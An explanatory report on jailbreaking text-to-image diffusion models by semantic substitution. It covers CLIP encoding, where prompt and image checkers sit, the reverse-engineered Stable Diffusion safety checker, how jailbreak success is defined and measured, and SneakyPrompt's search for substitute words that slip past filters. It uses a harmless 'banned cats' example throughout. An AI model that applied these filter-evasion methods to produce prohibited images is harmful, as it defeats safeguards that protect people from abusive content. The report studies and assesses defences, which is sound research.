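# Jailbreaking text-to-image diffusion models by semantic substitution, and how it differs from jailbreaking language models

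## How a text-to-image system works and where its safeguards sit

A text-to-image system turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, which run as online services. All three are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Operators add safeguards to block some kinds of pictures, such as a filter that rejects prompts containing certain words. Jailbreaking means getting a forbidden picture despite these safeguards. One method is semantic substitution, in which the user replaces a blocked word with another word, phrase or string of letters that the filter lets through but the generator still draws as the blocked thing.

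Whether a swap like this works depends on what each part of the system takes as input, so this section follows one prompt, "a cat on a sofa", through the whole system. Some of the examples assume that the operator has banned cats. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) used a similar harmless stand-in for prohibited content, placing a filter against cats and dogs behind DALL·E 2 to illustrate its attack without upsetting readers.

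### From the prompt to the picture

The design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion is its best-known descendant.

First the system splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the network handles. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, an OpenAI model, for this step and the next. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP converts text to lower case, uses a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and caps the sequence at 76. Common words usually get their own token, while the system splits rare or invented words into several. Any string of letters therefore yields tokens that go on to the next stage.

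That stage is the text encoder, a network that turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). It mixes information between positions, so the vector for "sofa" also carries some information about the "cat" that came before it. The encoder produces two outputs, and people call both of them the text embedding. The first is the full sequence of vectors, one per token, which guides image generation. The second is a single vector that CLIP takes from the marker at the end of the prompt. It represents the whole prompt and is the one used to compare a prompt with an image.

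The picture starts as noise in a small grid of numbers, called the image latent, rather than as noisy pixels. Diffusion on full-size pictures takes a lot of compute because a large network has to run again at every step. Rombach and colleagues mention 150 to 1,000 GPU days for training the strongest pixel-based models of the time. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, which has one half that compresses a picture into the latent and another, the image decoder, that rebuilds the picture from it. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each. The compression mostly removes fine detail that viewers would not notice.

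The denoiser works on this grid. Training mixes the latent z₀ of a real picture with random noise ε:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t counts the steps and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so that by the last step almost nothing but noise is left. (Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the derivation.) The denoiser receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the text embedding c of the picture's caption, and it has to predict the noise. Its error on one example is

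‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the prediction, and training adjusts the weights until the average error is small. To make a new picture, the system runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, takes part of it away and repeats this, anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand times.

The prompt enters through cross-attention, a layer that sits at several depths of the denoiser:

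Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the half-finished image latent, one for each location. The keys K and values V come from the text embedding, one of each per token, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each location, the model compares the query with every key, uses a softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and feeds the weighted average of the values into that location. The token "cat" will probably get a large weight where the cat's back is taking shape, as will "sofa" further down.

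The prompt affects the picture only through the rows of numbers that the denoiser receives. The denoiser has no access to the letters in "cat", so any other string that produced similar rows would have a similar effect.

After the last denoising step, the image decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Some later systems enlarge the components but keep much the same process. For example, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes other generators that put a language model in front of the diffusion model or don't use diffusion at all.

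### How CLIP links words to pictures

CLIP supplies the text encoder and the measure that several of the safeguards use. It consists of two networks, one for text and one for images, which Radford and colleagues trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for pairs with 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

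The training task is matching. Take a batch of 32,768 pictures and their 32,768 captions. That gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are right. Both networks output vectors of the same length, and training pulls the vectors of the right pairs together and pushes those of the wrong pairs apart. "Together" here means a high cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

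or in words, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It measures the angle between the vectors and ignores how long they are. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it comes to 24/25, or 0.96; for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which stand at right angles, it is 0; and doubling either vector changes nothing. The scale runs from −1 to 1. After training, the vector for "a cat on a sofa" should have a higher cosine similarity with a photograph of a cat on a sofa than with a photograph of a bridge.

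Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignores word order. Training that baseline to match captions with pictures, instead of predicting their words, made it another four times more efficient. They chose matching to save computation, but the matching objective scores each caption as a whole against a picture and has no term for preserving its wording.

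Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead uses a pretrained CLIP text encoder and keeps it frozen, so training the denoiser did not change how the encoder represents words. The encoder is also public, so anyone can run it and see which vectors a prompt produces.

### Two things called "latent space"

The literature uses "latent space" for two spaces. Rombach and colleagues use it for the space of image latents, the compressed pictures that the denoiser cleans up. In papers on jailbreaks and filters, the term often refers to the space of vectors that an encoder such as CLIP produces. A substitute described in these papers as close to a blocked word "in latent space" is close to it in the text-embedding space.

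An image latent represents a picture, possibly a noisy one, and the image decoder can turn it into pixels. The decoder can't do this with a text embedding, which represents the meaning of a prompt. The two can also vary independently. If the prompt "a cat on a sofa" is run twice with different starting noise, the text embedding is identical both times, but the image latents differ at every step and the final images show different cats. In semantic substitution, the attacker changes the text but not the starting noise, hoping that the new embedding will be close to the original.

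CLIP's image network maps finished pictures into the same space as its text vectors. A generated picture of a cat has an image latent, from which the generator's decoder built it, and can also have a CLIP embedding, computed afterwards from the pixels. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker uses the CLIP embedding.

### Where the safeguards sit

Suppose now that the operator has banned cats. There are several places along the path to enforce the ban.

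A prompt checker screens the prompt before the system generates an image. The simplest kind uses a word list and searches the prompt's text for words such as "cat". Yang and colleagues describe a second kind, which blocks any text whose embedding is within a certain distance of a forbidden word's embedding and so should also catch "kitten". Operators can also train a classifier on examples of allowed and forbidden prompts, or use a language model to check whether the prompt requests a cat. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) uses the embedding approach. It leaves CLIP unchanged, adds a small network that reshapes the embedding for safety purposes, and compares the prompt with sets of harmless and harmful concepts, whereas older filters compared it with one concept at a time.

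Concept removal acts on the generator, so even a prompt that gets past the checker produces a sofa with no cat on it. A developer can retrain some of the model's weights until "cat" no longer leads to cats. Alternatively, the system can leave the weights unchanged and push the image latent away from cats at each denoising step. Schramowski and Brack describe a model of the second type on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. It is a latent diffusion model that uses CLIP's fixed text encoder and suppresses inappropriate content as it generates an image. They add that what counts as inappropriate varies between cultures and keeps changing, which is a problem for any safeguard with a fixed list of concepts.

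An image checker judges the finished picture. It may be an ordinary classifier that takes only the picture as input and has been trained on labelled photographs to recognise cats. It may also use text, for example by computing the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and that of the prompt or a forbidden phrase. If the checker finds a cat, the user gets a black image or an error message. Stopping a request at this stage wastes the most computation, because the system has already generated the picture, but it is the only stage where a safeguard can check what the user would actually receive.

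Other authors use different categories. Yang and colleagues sort filters by what they check (text, images or both). In *Responsible Diffusion*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompt filters and safety checkers, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from what they call concept negation. Liu and colleagues sort both attacks and defences into four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. For semantic substitution, it matters whether a safeguard checks the letters, the embedding or the picture, because a substitute changes the letters completely, the embedding a little and, if it works, the picture hardly at all.

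### Stable Diffusion's original checker

Researchers have analyzed the safety checker released with the first versions of Stable Diffusion more thoroughly than any other safeguard. Hugging Face's model card, *stable diffusion v1 5*, tells users to run the model with this checker, which compares the model's output with fixed, deliberately hidden concepts. The checker's decision procedure had no public description, but its code was public, and *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the procedure from the code.

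The model first draws the picture. CLIP's image network then turns the picture into a vector v. The checker holds 17 stored vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each of them the CLIP embedding of a short text that names an unwanted concept, and each with its own threshold s₁ to s₁₇. It discards the picture if

cos(v, cᵢ) > sᵢ for any i from 1 to 17.

The checker also has a group of "special care" concepts. If the picture comes close to any of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds, which makes a block more likely.

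This filter checks the generated image and not the user's prompt, so this report calls it an image checker. Rewording a prompt affects its result only by changing the picture. Yang and colleagues reasonably class it as a filter that works on text and image together, because its stored vectors come from text.

The 17 texts fully determine what the checker detects, so a picture that resembles none of them passes, whatever it shows. The checker can also flag harmless images. When Boykis (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for dolphins to illustrate a blog post, it returned a black image. The system reports whether the checker has flagged an image but not why, and because the concepts are hidden, she could trace only the general procedure. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) avoided the checker in its experiments because of the high rate of false alarms, but still described it as suitable for warning users.

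### What the safeguards are for

According to Yang and colleagues, DALL·E 2 filtered 11 categories of content as of 2023, including hate, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. For the gravest cases, the European Union has written safeguards into law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times, in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

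A provider breaks the rule if its system exists to make such material. A provider of a general-purpose generator also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification to obtain, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, list prompt guardrails, content classifiers and output controls among the possible measures. Under the recitals, providers should also allow for foreseeable circumvention and correct it once somebody reports it. Typing a different word involves no technical modification, so on a plain reading providers have to account for semantic substitution, although the European Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft when it took effect. The ban on use also covers a deployer who gets around a lawful system's safeguards to make such images.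 For child sexual abuse material, the recitals allow for red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system in order to test it, where national law provides a defence.

The law addresses more than jailbreaks. UA.News, in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, reported that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban began. Such sites are built to produce these images, so their users have no filter to bypass.

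## What counts as a jailbreak of an image generator

Suppose an image-generation service bans pictures of cats, and a user types a made-up word in place of "cat". The prompt checker lets it through, and the generator draws a teapot. Researchers who study these attacks agree that getting a prompt past the checker is not enough to count as a jailbreak, but they disagree about what else is required, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

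### Two definitions

Yang and colleagues define a successful prompt by comparison with one that the filter blocks. Let F(M, p) be 1 if the filter blocks prompt p on model M, and 0 if it lets the prompt through. Take a target prompt pₜ with F(M, pₜ) = 1, such as "a cat on a sofa". Another prompt pₐ is adversarial relative to pₜ if

- F(M, pₐ) = 0, so the new prompt gets past the filter, and
- the picture M(pₐ) has a similar visual meaning to M(pₜ), the picture that the target prompt would have produced.

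The teapot meets the first condition but fails the second. The tester never sees M(pₜ), because the filter withholds it, so Yang and colleagues instead compare the new picture with the words of the blocked prompt, using the cosine similarity between the two CLIP embeddings.

A stricter definition comes from Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that runs several attacks against the same safeguards. They split the system into a prompt checker Cₚ, a diffusion model D and an image checker Cᵢ. For both checkers 1 means "safe, let it through", the reverse of Yang and colleagues' convention. They also add two functions that belong to the tester. Judge says whether a picture is harmful, and Align scores from 0 to 1 how well a picture fits a prompt. A jailbreak J rewrites a prohibited prompt p as J(p), and it succeeds only if all five of these conditions hold:

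| Condition | What it excludes when cats are banned |
|---|---|
| Cₚ(J(p)) = 1 | a synonym for "cat" that is also on the word list |
| D(J(p)) shows prohibited content | a made-up word that produces an empty sofa |
| Cᵢ(D(J(p))) = 1 | a perfectly good cat that the image checker catches, so the user never receives it |
| Judge(D(J(p))) = 1 | a furry cushion that the attacker would like to count as a cat |
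| Align(p, D(J(p))) = 1 | a cat up a tree, when the request was for one on a sofa |

The second and fourth conditions overlap. One is a fact about the picture and the other is how the tester establishes it, so in an experiment they require the same check. The judge still adds something to the two-part definition, under which a picture counts as harmful only because it resembles a harmful request. A picture with the right sofa and light but no cat could get a decent similarity score, but a judge would reject it.

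The benchmark's definition is looser in one respect, because it starts from any prompt that requests prohibited content, even if the checkers would not have blocked the original prompt.

Concept removal fits neither definition well. If the only safeguard is a model that has unlearned cats, no filter blocks "a cat on a sofa", so Yang and colleagues' definition, which starts from a blocked prompt, doesn't apply. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) instead starts from a prompt that fails to produce the sensitive picture because of a safeguard of any kind, including a change inside the model. The attack succeeds if the system returns a picture whose similarity to the original prompt exceeds a threshold. This covers the user who asked for a cat and got an empty sofa, but without a separate judge, whether an attack counts as a success depends entirely on the similarity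 score and the choice of threshold.

### Bypass rate and attack success rate

The bypass rate is the share of all prompts that pass every checker, whatever the picture shows. The attack success rate is the share of all prompts that pass every checker and also produce the prohibited content. The two rates can differ widely. In one attack that Jin and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of all prompts passed both checkers, but only 8.25% of all prompts produced harmful pictures.

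Their measured attack success rate is also looser than their own definition, because it leaves out the requirement that the picture match the original request. A separate alignment score gives the share of pictures that match. The number of pictures that were both harmful and a match can't be worked out from these two figures, so the attack success rate is only an upper limit on the share of prompts that meet all five conditions.

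The meaning of "bypass rate" has changed even within one project. In the May 2023 version of *SneakyPrompt*, Yang and colleagues counted a bypass only if the picture kept the forbidden meaning. The later version counts every prompt that passes the filter and measures meaning separately, with the FID score. FID measures the statistical similarity between two sets of images (lower scores mean more similar sets), so it can't show how many individual pictures lost the forbidden meaning.

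Yang and colleagues report a 100% bypass rate for successful prompts re-used on DALL·E 2, but this is not a rate of successful jailbreaks. They scored the pictures against a collection of real sensitive images, with lower scores meaning closer resemblance. The DALL·E 2 pictures scored 243, which is closer to the 299 for pictures of cats and dogs than to the 113 for harmful pictures from an unfiltered Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2's different style may explain part of that, and Yang and colleagues do say that the re-used prompts produced prohibited images. The 100% also covers only prompts that had already got through once, and the first-time bypass rate was 57%.

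The bypass rate is uninformative for models that use concept removal. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these models never block a prompt, so their bypass rate is always 1. For them, it instead reports the average CLIP similarity between the generated images and the original unsafe prompts.

### Neighbouring attacks and failures

In an untargeted attack, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) define it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the attacker makes a small change to an ordinary prompt so that the picture no longer matches what the prompt describes. Typos or a few random characters at the end can be enough, and the model doesn't need to have any safeguards. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, found that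 natural sentences can also produce mismatched pictures. When they asked for a photo of a cat tracking bears, 96% of the pictures had no cat in them. Semantic substitution, by contrast, fails if the picture loses the intended meaning.

Harmful prompts that no filter covers are a separate case, because they need no rewording. Stable Diffusion's original checker blocked 63% of the 200 harmful prompts that Yang and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. The other 37% passed unchanged, so under the two-part definition no prompt can be adversarial relative to them. A filter can also miss nearly all of a category. Azure's text moderation service caught 1.3% of the copyright prompts that Jin and colleagues gave it and 2.6% of those about politics or disinformation. The operator can close such gaps by widening the filter's coverage, but this does not stop substitutes for the words it already covers.

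The benchmark's attack tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, as the prompt checker. In a separate test, that model missed about 16% of harmful prompts, so some of the prompts counted as an attack's successes might have passed the checker in their original wording. Running the original prompts as a control would show how many.

A backdoor is a trigger that somebody plants in a model during training so that an innocent-looking word later produces a particular picture. To a user, the trigger can look just like a substitute word, but semantic substitution takes place when the system is already in use and works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they occur.

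Someone who downloads an open model can also delete the image checker or retrain the weights to restore a removed concept. With no safeguard left, the plain word "cat" works and no substitute is needed.

### How much the attacker can see

Researchers also classify attacks by the attacker's access to the system. A white-box attacker, in Zhang and colleagues' terms, knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate how a small change in the prompt would affect the result. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns. Grey-box access lies in between, though papers define the categories differently. *GenBreak* (2025) gives its grey-box attacker every picture, including those the safety filter flags, but no access to the parameters. This setting is meant for openly released models. Its black-box attacker, facing a commercial service, gets no picture when the safeguard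 is triggered and has to prepare prompts on another model in the hope that they also work on the service.

Yang and colleagues describe their access as closed-box, their word for black-box, but their attacker also runs a text encoder locally. For DALL·E 2, whose encoder is not public, they used a similar CLIP model as a stand-in. For Stable Diffusion, the local encoder was identical to the target's, so "grey-box" seems a fairer name for that case.

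*Ring-A-Bell*, a tool that looks for prompts which bring back removed concepts, has caused more confusion. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) first describe a model-specific attack that compares the noise predictions of the protected denoiser with those of an unprotected one. This attack requires white-box access to the target and a second, similar model without the safeguard. *Ring-A-Bell* itself needs neither. It uses only a general text encoder to build a representation of the concept, and it prepares its prompts offline. They call it model-agnostic for this reason, and tried its prompts on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, whose internals they could not inspect.

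Jin and colleagues call *Ring-A-Bell* model-agnostic in their survey of earlier work but white-box in their experiments. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) also classes it as white-box, a category it defines broadly enough to include any attack that uses "accessible representations". Like *Ring-A-Bell*, *SneakyPrompt* uses a local text encoder, so it would also be white-box under that definition, but both papers class it as black-box. The 2026 paper also classes Prompting4Debugging as black-box, although Hsu and colleagues show that the attack's objective contains the target model's own noise predictions.

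The white-box label for *Ring-A-Bell* has some basis when the target uses the same public CLIP encoder, but very little when the target is a closed service. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) more informatively classes it as an offline attack, one that never interacts with its target. Because people use "white-box" and "black-box" loosely, it is safer to ask which components the attacker had, how many queries they could make, and whether they could see the images that the filter blocked.

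### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the operator bans both dogs and cats. A user asks for a cat on a sofa, using a substitute for "cat", and receives a picture of a dog in a garden that the image checker missed. The attack fails under both definitions because the picture doesn't match the request. The benchmark's measured attack success rate would still include it as a success, and an operator has good reason to count it too, since a banned picture went out. But it is weak evidence about semantic substitution, because the substitute did not carry the meaning of "cat".

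Randomness makes more trouble. The formulas write M(p) and D(p) as if each prompt had one picture, when in fact the picture also depends on the starting noise, which the system draws from a random seed. A prompt may produce a cat that slips past the image checker with one seed, and an obvious cat or no cat at all with the next. So success belongs to a prompt and a seed together, and the prompt alone has only a probability of success, q. If a tester makes N pictures with independent seeds and accepts one success among them, the prompt's chance of counting as a jailbreak is

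1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each picture independently has a probability q = 0.2 of success, the chance of at least one success is 20% with one picture and 89% with ten, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

Yang and colleagues deal with this by reporting both one-time and re-use rates. Against an image classifier that blocked cats and dogs, their search found a passing prompt 99% of the time, but only 59% of runs passed when they re-used the successful prompts. Filters that check only the text showed no such drop, because they receive the same words whatever the seed and give the same result until someone updates them. The re-use rate is probably the better guide to how much harm a published list of prompts could do, while the one-time rate fits an attacker willing to keep searching.

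The remaining difficulty is that people often disagree about whether a picture is harmful, though they seldom disagree about whether it contains a cat. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) gives a mild example, a picture generated from a request for a stubbed toe with nothing gory. Of 25 raters, 14 found it moderately harmful and 10 mostly harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs from 637 people, with about 20 to 30 ratings per pair. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study deliberately used pairs that earlier raters had disagreed about, so agreement on an ordinary sample would presumably be higher.

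Expert ratings don't settle whether an image is unsafe either. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a quarter of the images were judged safe by most expert raters but unsafe by a demographically diverse group.

The same problem affects the prompts that attacks start from. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, the annotators labelled 36% of them safe or irrelevant. Any test that uses those prompts without relabelling them will include attempts to "jailbreak" harmless requests. For their own attack tests, Jin and colleagues report two success rates, one judged by GPT-4o and one verified by human annotators. They left copyright out of those tests because they found the verdicts too hard to check by hand.

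## Why a different word can produce the same picture

A substitute has to pass the checker and still make the generator draw the banned thing. This is possible because the checker and the generator process the prompt separately, and nothing in the design makes their results agree. Yang and colleagues picture prompts with a similar meaning as a ball in text-embedding space, with the filter's boundary cutting through it. The attacker wants a prompt inside the ball but on the permitted side of the boundary.

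### The argument and its premises

Writing out the premises makes the argument easier to test:

1. The checker and the generator process the prompt separately.
2. The generator draws the banned thing for a whole region of text-embedding space, not just for one string.
3. The checker leaves part of that region open.
4. At least one string that a user can type has its embedding in the open part.

If all four premises are true, some prompt passes the checker and still produces the banned image. Yang and colleagues leave the last premise implicit, but the argument needs it. Text-embedding space is continuous while the number of possible prompts is finite, so a gap in the checker's coverage could contain no prompts.

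Operators build these systems so that the filter and the generator process the prompt separately. A word list matches letters. The text classifier that Yang and colleagues tested is a different network from the generator's encoder, and its developer trained it on Reddit posts, whereas CLIP learned from image captions. A checker that uses the generator's own CLIP encoder processes the prompt more like the generator does, but it normally compares a single vector for the whole prompt, while the denoiser uses the full sequence of vectors. Two prompts can therefore have similar single vectors but rather different sequences, or the reverse.

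The claim about a region has some mathematical support. The denoiser is a continuous function of the text embedding, so if the starting noise stays the same, a small enough change to the embedding changes the picture only slightly. Write G(c) for the picture that the system makes from embedding c. If G(c) is clearly a cat, there is some distance r such that

G(c′) is also a cat whenever ‖c′ − c‖ < r.

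This guarantees a ball of some size around c, but a tiny ball might contain no other prompt. The region is probably much larger, since prompts with "kitten" and "tomcat" also produce pictures of cats. It also need not be a single ball.

Whether part of the region is left unblocked depends on the checker. A word list certainly leaves part of it unblocked, because it blocks only prompts that contain a listed word. Yang and colleagues represent every filter as a boundary in text-embedding space, which only approximates how word lists and image checkers work. A word list can block one prompt and pass another with almost the same embedding, and an image checker's result depends on a picture that changes with the starting noise.

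Concept removal leaves no checker to pass, so the third premise becomes that the developer's changes missed at least one embedding that used to produce a cat. Yang and colleagues expected their attack to work on such models too, but they tested no filters of this kind.

### A worked example with a threshold

Suppose a prompt checker computes the cosine similarity between each prompt's embedding and the embedding of "cat", and blocks any prompt that scores 0.90 or more. The generator draws a cat for prompts that score 0.80 or more, with a few exceptions. These numbers are invented.

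| Prompt | Similarity to "cat" | Picture | Checker set at 0.90 | Checker set at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kitten" | 0.93 | a cat | blocks | blocks |
| a substitute | 0.85 | a cat | passes | blocks |
| "puppy" | 0.82 | a puppy | passes | blocks |
| "bridge" | 0.40 | a bridge | passes | passes |

The substitute gets through because its score lies between 0.80, where the model starts producing cats, and 0.90, where the filter starts blocking prompts. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.80 closes this gap but also blocks requests for puppies.

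A prompt for a puppy can score as similar to "cat" without producing a picture of a cat, because the score compresses hundreds of numbers into one and a puppy has a lot in common with a cat. The lower threshold therefore also blocks some prompts that would not have drawn a cat.

A threshold of 0.83 would sort these four prompts correctly. But if somebody found another substitute that scored 0.81, no threshold could correctly sort both it and the puppy prompt, which scores 0.82. An error-free threshold exists only if every prompt that produces a cat scores higher than every prompt that doesn't.

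These invented scores compare one text with another. CLIP similarities between a text and a picture are much lower, even when the two match well. For example, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 0.298 between their test prompts and the pictures those prompts produced without a filter.

### Why a made-up word has an embedding

Many substitutes in early studies were strings that aren't in any dictionary. A person would probably skip over such a string, but the text encoder converts it into vectors like any other input.

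CLIP splits such a string into shorter tokens using byte pair encoding (*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, 2021). To build the vocabulary, developers start with the smallest units of text and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. The smallest units stay in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can split any word without returning an error. For example, "blorptable" might become "bl", "orp" and "table".

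Each token has a learned vector, and the encoder processes those vectors the same way whether or not the tokens form an English word. CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly 120 trillion three-token sequences.

Each of those trillions of strings has an embedding, but most of them presumably don't mean much. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) offers one explanation of why some do. Image generators learn to associate pieces of words with visual concepts, often in several languages, because developers collect multilingual captions from the internet. An invented word can then get its meaning from its pieces. This can't be the full explanation, because the same paper also reports good results with fragments that don't match the tokenizer's boundaries.

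### How much a few characters can change

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, found that a small change in spelling, which a person might read as a typo, can greatly change the meaning that CLIP's text encoder assigns to a prompt.

They added one extra "word" of five characters to the end of an ordinary prompt. If x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with the extra characters and E the text encoder, they looked for the x′ that minimises

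cos(E(x), E(x′)),

so that the new embedding points as far away as possible from the old one. They needed only the text encoder for this and ran no image generation during the search, which is why they call the attack query-free. Afterwards they generated ten pictures for each of 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how well the pictures matched the text.

The average CLIP similarity was 0.277 without any extra characters. Five random characters barely lowered it, to 0.271. Characters chosen by the best of three search methods lowered it to 0.203, a drop of more than three times the standard deviation of the scores without extra characters. In another experiment, extra characters aimed at one object in the scene tended to make that object disappear while the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

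This result came from characters chosen with access to CLIP's encoder. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 survey attributes it to "five random characters", but those were the control condition and had almost no effect. CLIP is fairly robust to accidental typing but fragile when someone chooses the characters this way.

One of the prompts described a bicycle against a brick wall. When Zhuang and colleagues added characters they had found by search, including an E, the new pictures seemed to show something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The obvious explanation, that "wall" and "E" had combined into the film's title, was mostly wrong. Adding only the letter or the title gave similarity scores of 0.297 and 0.291, close to the plain prompt's 0.293, while the characters found by search scored 0.217. A filter designer who relies on explanations that make sense to a human reader will probably miss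 many attacks.

The study is only indirect evidence for semantic substitution, since it changed a few letters and moved the embedding a long way. A substitute has to change the letters of a word completely and leave the embedding nearly where it was. What the two have in common is that closeness in spelling is a poor guide to closeness in text-embedding space. The sample was also small, with 20 prompts and one encoder. (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, have since trained CLIP text encoders to be less sensitive to such changes.)

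### SneakyPrompt

Yang and colleagues tested whether substitute words could get past real filters and still produce the same picture. They describe SneakyPrompt, which they first posted in May 2023, as the first automated attack of this kind; earlier researchers had written their prompts by hand. The program replaces the words in a blocked prompt most likely to have triggered the filter and submits the result. It then adjusts its next attempt based on whether the filter let the prompt through and how well the returned picture matches the original wording. It learns these adjustments through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

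In the cat-and-dog demonstration on DALL·E 2, the added filter was Stable Diffusion's image checker with cats and dogs as its stored concepts. The program found prompts that omitted the words "cat" and "dog", passed the filter, and still produced recognisable cats and dogs.

However, the rest of each sentence also indicates the animal. One of the cat prompts still contains "tabby", and one of the dog prompts still mentions a wet nose and an owner. These clues may contribute as much to the picture as the substitute does. This matters little to an operator, because the user gets the banned picture either way. But it weakens the claim that the substitute lies near "cat" in text-embedding space. Running the same sentences without the substitute would show how much it adds.

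The main tests used 100 prompts about cats and dogs for the animal classifier and 200 harmful prompts for the other filters. All the filters except the last ran with Stable Diffusion.

| Filter | What it judges | Passed in the first search | Average queries | Passed when re-used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | the prompt | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | the prompt | 78.8% | 19.7 | 100% |
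| Stable Diffusion's original checker | the picture, against stored texts | 100% | 9.5 | 69.4% |
| Image classifier | the picture | 100% | 17.2 | 71.5% |
| Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | the picture | 100% | 22.3 | 69.7% |
| Cat-and-dog classifier | the picture | 99.4% | 17.3 | 59.3% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | unknown | 57.2% | 24.5 | 100% |

Both versions of the paper report the same bypass rates, although they define the rate differently. The May 2023 version divides by the total number of queries, but a search that needs 9.5 queries for each success can't have a success rate of 100% per query. The figures fit the later definition instead, so they don't show that every picture kept its meaning.

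Separate evidence on meaning comes from the similarity between the new pictures and the original prompts. It averaged 0.291 for the word list and between 0.267 and 0.289 for the other filters, compared with 0.298 for pictures made from the original prompts with no filter. Over the same prompts, the text classifier's average probability of a harmful request fell from 0.976 to 0.482, just under the cut-off of 0.5. Yang and colleagues present these figures as an explanation of why the attack works, but the figures only confirm that it worked, because the program was searching for prompts that pass the filter and score well on similarity. Still, the fourth premise requires only that such prompts exist.

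The word list leaves a much larger gap than the text classifier, which generalises from examples. The program got past the word list in about two queries with hardly any loss of similarity. It needed about 20 queries on average to get past the classifier, failed on a fifth of the prompts, and produced the lowest similarity of all. This is expected under the mismatch argument, because usable substitutes should become rarer and drift further from the original meaning as the gap narrows.

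Yang and colleagues instead conclude that filters with more parameters are more robust, but their evidence is weak. The largest filter, a text classifier with 67 million parameters, was the only one on Stable Diffusion that stopped a substantial share of prompts. But among the other filters, the classifier on CLIP embeddings took more queries to bypass than the ordinary image classifier, which is about ten times larger.

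In May, they suggested blocking meaningless words as a simple defence. By November, they had added a filter that rejected non-English words, but the attack still worked nearly as often with common English words. Ordinary words, as well as gibberish, can therefore produce a banned image.

They reported the results to OpenAI and Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, before publication. Stability AI was interested in using the results to build better filters, and OpenAI did not respond.

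### Does the attacker need the same text encoder?

Commercial services often keep their text encoders secret. This secrecy would be a strong protection if a substitute worked only with the encoder the attacker used to find it.

Yang and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt against Stable Diffusion with two local encoders, one identical to the target's and one different. Both gave a bypass rate of 100%, a re-use rate of about 69%, and nearly the same number of queries (9.6 with the identical encoder and 9.5 with the different one). But the pictures were closer to those of the original prompts with the identical encoder, with an FID of 97 instead of 108.

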